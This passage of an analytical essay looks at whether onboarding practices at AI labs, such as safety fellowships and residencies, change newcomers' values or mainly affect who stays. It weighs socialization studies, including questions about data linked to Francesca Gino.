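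The experiment measured neither values nor role innovation, and Cable and colleagues said future studies should examine innovation. They also expected orientation focused on the company to change newcomers' values more than orientation focused on the individual. The results therefore don't show that affirming people's identities makes them more independent, but they suggest that it makes people more likely to stay. If doubters at an AI lab feel welcome and stay, a later staff survey could find more disagreement even if the welcome hasn't changed anyone's opinion.

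A second experiment, with 175 students doing temporary work in a university laboratory, produced similar results but deserves less weight. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the students' data. Neither co-author had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over allegations of data fraud, which she has fought (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Her lawsuit against the university was still going in July 2026, according to one of her accusers (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*). None of this proves that the student experiment is wrong.

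There is less reason to doubt the call center data. Both co-authors say that Gino did not collect them, and Cable wrote in 2023 that the team had rerun the analysis and got the same results. Outsiders can't check those results because a confidentiality agreement with Wipro prevents the team from publishing the data.

### How AI labs differ

The newcomers in Bauer and colleagues' samples were 28 years old on average and mostly had degrees, so they were fairly similar to AI residents in age and education, but their situations were often different.

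Short placements should produce less real change in values because they leave less time for it. Cable and colleagues say full socialization takes six months or more, while Anthropic's standard safety fellowship now lasts four months. Temporary workers do still respond to how an employer treats them. *Getting newcomers engaged* surveyed 140 university students at the end of a work placement and found that those with a more institutionalized entry felt they fitted in better, but this kind of entry wasn't directly linked to being more engaged in their work. Because the students were surveyed only once, the study can't rule out that some of them felt they fitted in from the start.

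A placement also lets both sides find out whether they like each other. *Do I Really Want to Work* (2014) proposes a model in which interns who already feel some fit seek information, employers' social tactics help them learn more, and what they learn affects whether they accept a job. This is close to what Raffel described at Google. Better matching would raise agreement among those who stay, with little change in what they value.

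Strong prior convictions should shrink the effect of onboarding. Someone who has spent years thinking about AI risk should be harder to sway than a new auditor with no particular theory of auditing. Jones's result on self-confidence is consistent with this, although confidence in one's ability isn't quite the same as confidence in one's opinions. Onboarding also has little to change in newcomers who already agree with the lab, and Cable and colleagues expected the style of orientation to matter less for people who already fit.

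Newcomers' existing views are less protective on questions they haven't considered. A philosopher may arrive with firm views about whether AI could be conscious but none about how long a safety test should delay a release. She could pick up her team's view on the second question within weeks and barely notice.

Outside demand should also weaken pressure to conform. In socialization theory, newcomers are easy to influence because they are anxious, but a researcher with two other offers has less reason to be. She can also leave if she disagrees, so departures would probably explain more of the agreement among remaining staff than they did at the accounting firms. Call centers also had high turnover, at 50% to 70% a year, but Wipro's agents were often burning out, while an AI researcher may be leaving for a rival that pays more. An hour of orientation would probably do less to keep her. Outside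 demand would make the least difference for people with little bargaining power, such as a career changer in OpenAI's Residency.

Peers from the same intellectual community could strengthen or weaken the company's influence on a fellow's views. Many safety fellows have read the same forums and may know each other from earlier programs, so some of their shared views come from before the fellowship. The company's influence should be stronger than the studies of other employers suggest when the community agrees with it, because a fellow will hear the same view from her mentor and her friends, and weaker when the community disagrees. Bauer and colleagues found that acceptance by colleagues was strongly related to commitment to the employer, with a correlation of 0.40, but a fellow who would keep her friends if she quit has less reason to change her opinions to be accepted at work.
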